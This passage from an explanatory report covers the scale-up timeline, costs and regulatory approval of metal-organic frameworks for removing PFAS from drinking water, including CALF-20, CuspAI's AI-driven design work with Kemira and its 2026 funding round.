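The best-known framework to get through this stage is CALF-20, which captures carbon dioxide from factory exhaust. George Shimizu's group at the University of Calgary developed it from zinc and two small, cheap organic molecules, oxalate and triazolate, and applied for a patent around 2013. In *A scalable metal-organic framework as a durable physisorbent for carbon dioxide capture*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) reported that CALF-20 forms in a single step and withstood more than 450,000 cycles with steam, and that they could make it in batches of several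 kilograms. By then the Canadian company Svante was testing it on exhaust from a cement plant near Vancouver, at about a tonne of carbon dioxide a day. In 2023 the German chemical company BASF announced that it could produce several hundred tonnes a year for Svante.

Going from patent application to industrial production took about ten years, even for a framework with unusually cheap ingredients and an easy recipe. AI did not shorten any of this, but generative design would have helped mainly at the very beginning. Most of the time went into proving that the material lasts, shaping it, building equipment around it and learning to make it in bulk.

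A PFAS framework that took equally long would reach tonne-scale production around 2036. That is well after the US deadline for PFOS and PFOA, even if EPA extends it to 2031, so most US water systems will already have bought carbon or resin. They could still switch to the framework when the old filling runs out if its granules were the right size for the existing tanks, which makes shaping important commercially as well as technically.

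Several hundred tonnes a year would also supply only a few waterworks like the one in the table, which might serve a quarter of a million people and needs about 170 tonnes for one filling. If the framework worked with three minutes' contact instead of ten, about 50 tonnes would be enough. Kemira would probably have to show a chemical manufacturer orders from several cities before anyone built a plant for a new linker.

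### How long a dearer adsorbent has to last

*Techno-economic Analysis of Metal–Organic Frameworks for Hydrogen and Natural Gas Storage* (DeSantis et al., 2017) estimates what four frameworks would cost to make on a large scale. The estimates were $35 to $71 per kilogram with organic solvents, which most laboratory recipes use, and $13 to $36 with water as the solvent or by grinding the ingredients together with very little liquid. They were made before anyone sold frameworks in bulk, and they leave out shaping and profit. New activated carbon costs around $4 per kilogram.

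If an adsorbent is in balance with the water flowing past it, its cost per cubic metre of water is simple to work out. A kilogram with an affinity A, in cubic metres per kilogram, treats A cubic metres before it is exhausted. (The number is the same in litres per gram.) With a price P per kilogram, the cost is

cost per cubic metre = P/A.

The density of the bed cancels out, so a framework that costs nine times as much as carbon needs nine times the affinity. If the two materials have the same density, it also has to last nine times as long. The table uses an assumed carbon life of 30,000 bed volumes, close to the age of the old filters in Uppsala, and compares each framework with new carbon at $4 and reactivated carbon at an assumed $2.

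| Framework price per kilogram | Times as long as new carbon | Times as long as reactivated carbon | Life needed to match new carbon, with ten minutes' contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 years |
| $36 | 9 | 18 | 5.1 years |
| $71 | 18 | 36 | 10 years |

At $36 per kilogram, the framework has to treat 270,000 bed volumes to compete with new carbon. In the example with 20 parts per trillion of PFOS, that requires an affinity of 540 litres per gram. The iron framework's affinity in tap water was at least 80 litres per gram, so a material that only matched it might have to improve almost sevenfold.

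Each change of filling also requires labour, transport and waste treatment, so a longer-lasting bed saves on these costs. If they come to $1 per kilogram for either material, the $36 framework has to last 7.4 times as long as new carbon to break even, instead of 9 times. A shorter contact time would also allow smaller tanks, which would save money at a new plant but not at one that already has tanks for carbon.

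Reuse helps much more. Suppose the operator uses the $36 framework ten times and each of the nine washes costs $3 per kilogram, including destruction of the PFAS. The total is $63, or $6.30 per use. Each use then has to last only 1.6 times as long as a filling of new carbon, or 3.2 times as long as reactivated carbon. For Kemira, a candidate that survives many washes could be worth more than one that binds PFOS three times as strongly but can be used only once.

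The comparison also depends on the pollutant. Carbon holds PFBS and GenX poorly, so it may last much less time where the bed has to be changed when those molecules break through. If carbon lasts only 5,000 bed volumes before GenX breaks through, the $36 framework needs to last 45,000 to match it on cost, which takes less than a year at ten minutes' contact. In the United States, demand for GenX removal depends partly on whether EPA withdraws its GenX limit. For PFBS, resin would also be a stronger competitor than carbon, and a framework has to beat whichever existing material is cheapest for the water being treated.

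### Approval for drinking water

A filter material must not add anything harmful to the water. Nearly all US states require products that touch drinking water to meet the NSF/ANSI/CAN 61 standard. A laboratory exposes the material to water and measures what it releases. One product may generally contribute no more than a tenth of a contaminant's legal limit, so a chromium framework could release at most 10 micrograms of chromium per litre. For a new linker, toxicologists would first have to work out a safe level.

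New kinds of adsorbent can be certified under this standard, as Fluoro-Sorb, a modified clay for removing PFAS, has been. The waterworks still needs permission from its state regulator, which will usually ask for pilot data. EPA's 2024 rule lists carbon, ion exchange and two types of high-pressure membrane as the best available technologies. A utility may use something else, such as a framework, but it has to show that it works. The manufacturer also has to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical.

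The European Union's Drinking Water Directive says that filter media must not endanger health, encourage microbes to grow or contaminate the water more than necessary. It leaves the approval of particular filter media largely to the member states, so a company may have to seek approval more than once. The EU-wide lists of permitted substances that apply from the end of 2026 are for materials such as those in pipes and fittings. Under EU chemical law, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year generally has to register it, and the safety data required increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Filling the filters of one large waterworks would take more than 100 tonnes of a framework.

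Industrial process water, which Kemira also mentions, would be an easier first use. A factory that treats its own waste water needs a discharge permit, but its filter does not need drinking-water certification. The water also often contains more PFAS, so an early version of the material would not have to work at a few parts per trillion.

### CuspAI's new money and the priority of water

On 20 July 2026 CuspAI confirmed its $450 million Series B at a valuation of $2.6 billion. That valuation is five times the figure one source gave Kahn for the September 2025 round. Dina reports that Kleiner Perkins and New Enterprise Associates led the Series B, with money from Jeff Bezos's investment fund and backing from the UK government.

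On the same day, the company set up the AI Materials Foundry. More than 45 businesses and research groups have joined it, Dina reports, and they plan to share data, laboratories and computing power. Nvidia supplies computing, and Meta's research laboratory supplies a model for simulating atoms. The Foundry could fill the biggest gap in the PFAS project, since CuspAI needs laboratories to make its designs and send back the results. Making 20 frameworks costs very little compared with $450 million.

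But the partners have other priorities. Five of the seven founding partners that Dina names work in the chip industry: Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research build machines for chip factories, Nvidia designs chips and Samsung makes them. Laboratories that specialise in thin films on silicon are not set up to measure PFOS at parts per trillion or run river water through columns for a year. CuspAI's description of itself in its joint May announcement with Kemira lists its markets as semiconductors, energy and climate, but not water. It also names Martin van den Brink, the former president of the chip-machine maker ASML, as an adviser.

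CuspAI's move into chips won't necessarily hurt its PFAS work. Chip factories use PFAS and have to deal with them in their wastewater, so CuspAI's new partners could become customers for the same kind of adsorbent. Its agreement with Kemira also continues, and in May the two companies said they were planning projects on other classes of material. But CuspAI now has to divide its attention between water treatment and customers who can pay far more for a better material. The pace of the next phase probably depends more on Kemira, which has the expertise in water and the stronger reason to finish.

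Coyne, whose firm co-led the July round, writes that CuspAI's system is "already working in the field" and gives the PFAS search as his example, describing how it narrowed 300 trillion possible structures to 20 designs. A paying customer has used the design system, but no material from it is treating water. Antti Salminen, Kemira's chief executive, was more cautious in May, when he spoke of "a credible path toward a next-generation PFAS remediation product".

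A Swedish project that won funding in October takes a different approach. Linköping University's *Tailor-made thin materials to remove PFAS from water* (2026) reports that Johanna Rosén, a professor of materials science, has received a five-year grant of 32 million kronor from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. Her group wants to capture and break down PFAS with sheets one or two atoms thick. It has promising early results for some of these materials and has begun developing a language model trained on more than 5,000 scientific articles to find gaps in what researchers have tried.

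This project uses AI to help chemists read, whereas CuspAI uses it to propose structures. The project's budget is also less than a hundredth of CuspAI's latest funding round. But the team includes Anneli Kruve of Stockholm University, who specialises in analysing PFAS and other contaminants, and it plans from the start to identify what the PFAS molecules turn into. Rosén warns that splitting a PFAS molecule often leaves a shorter one that is at least as dangerous.
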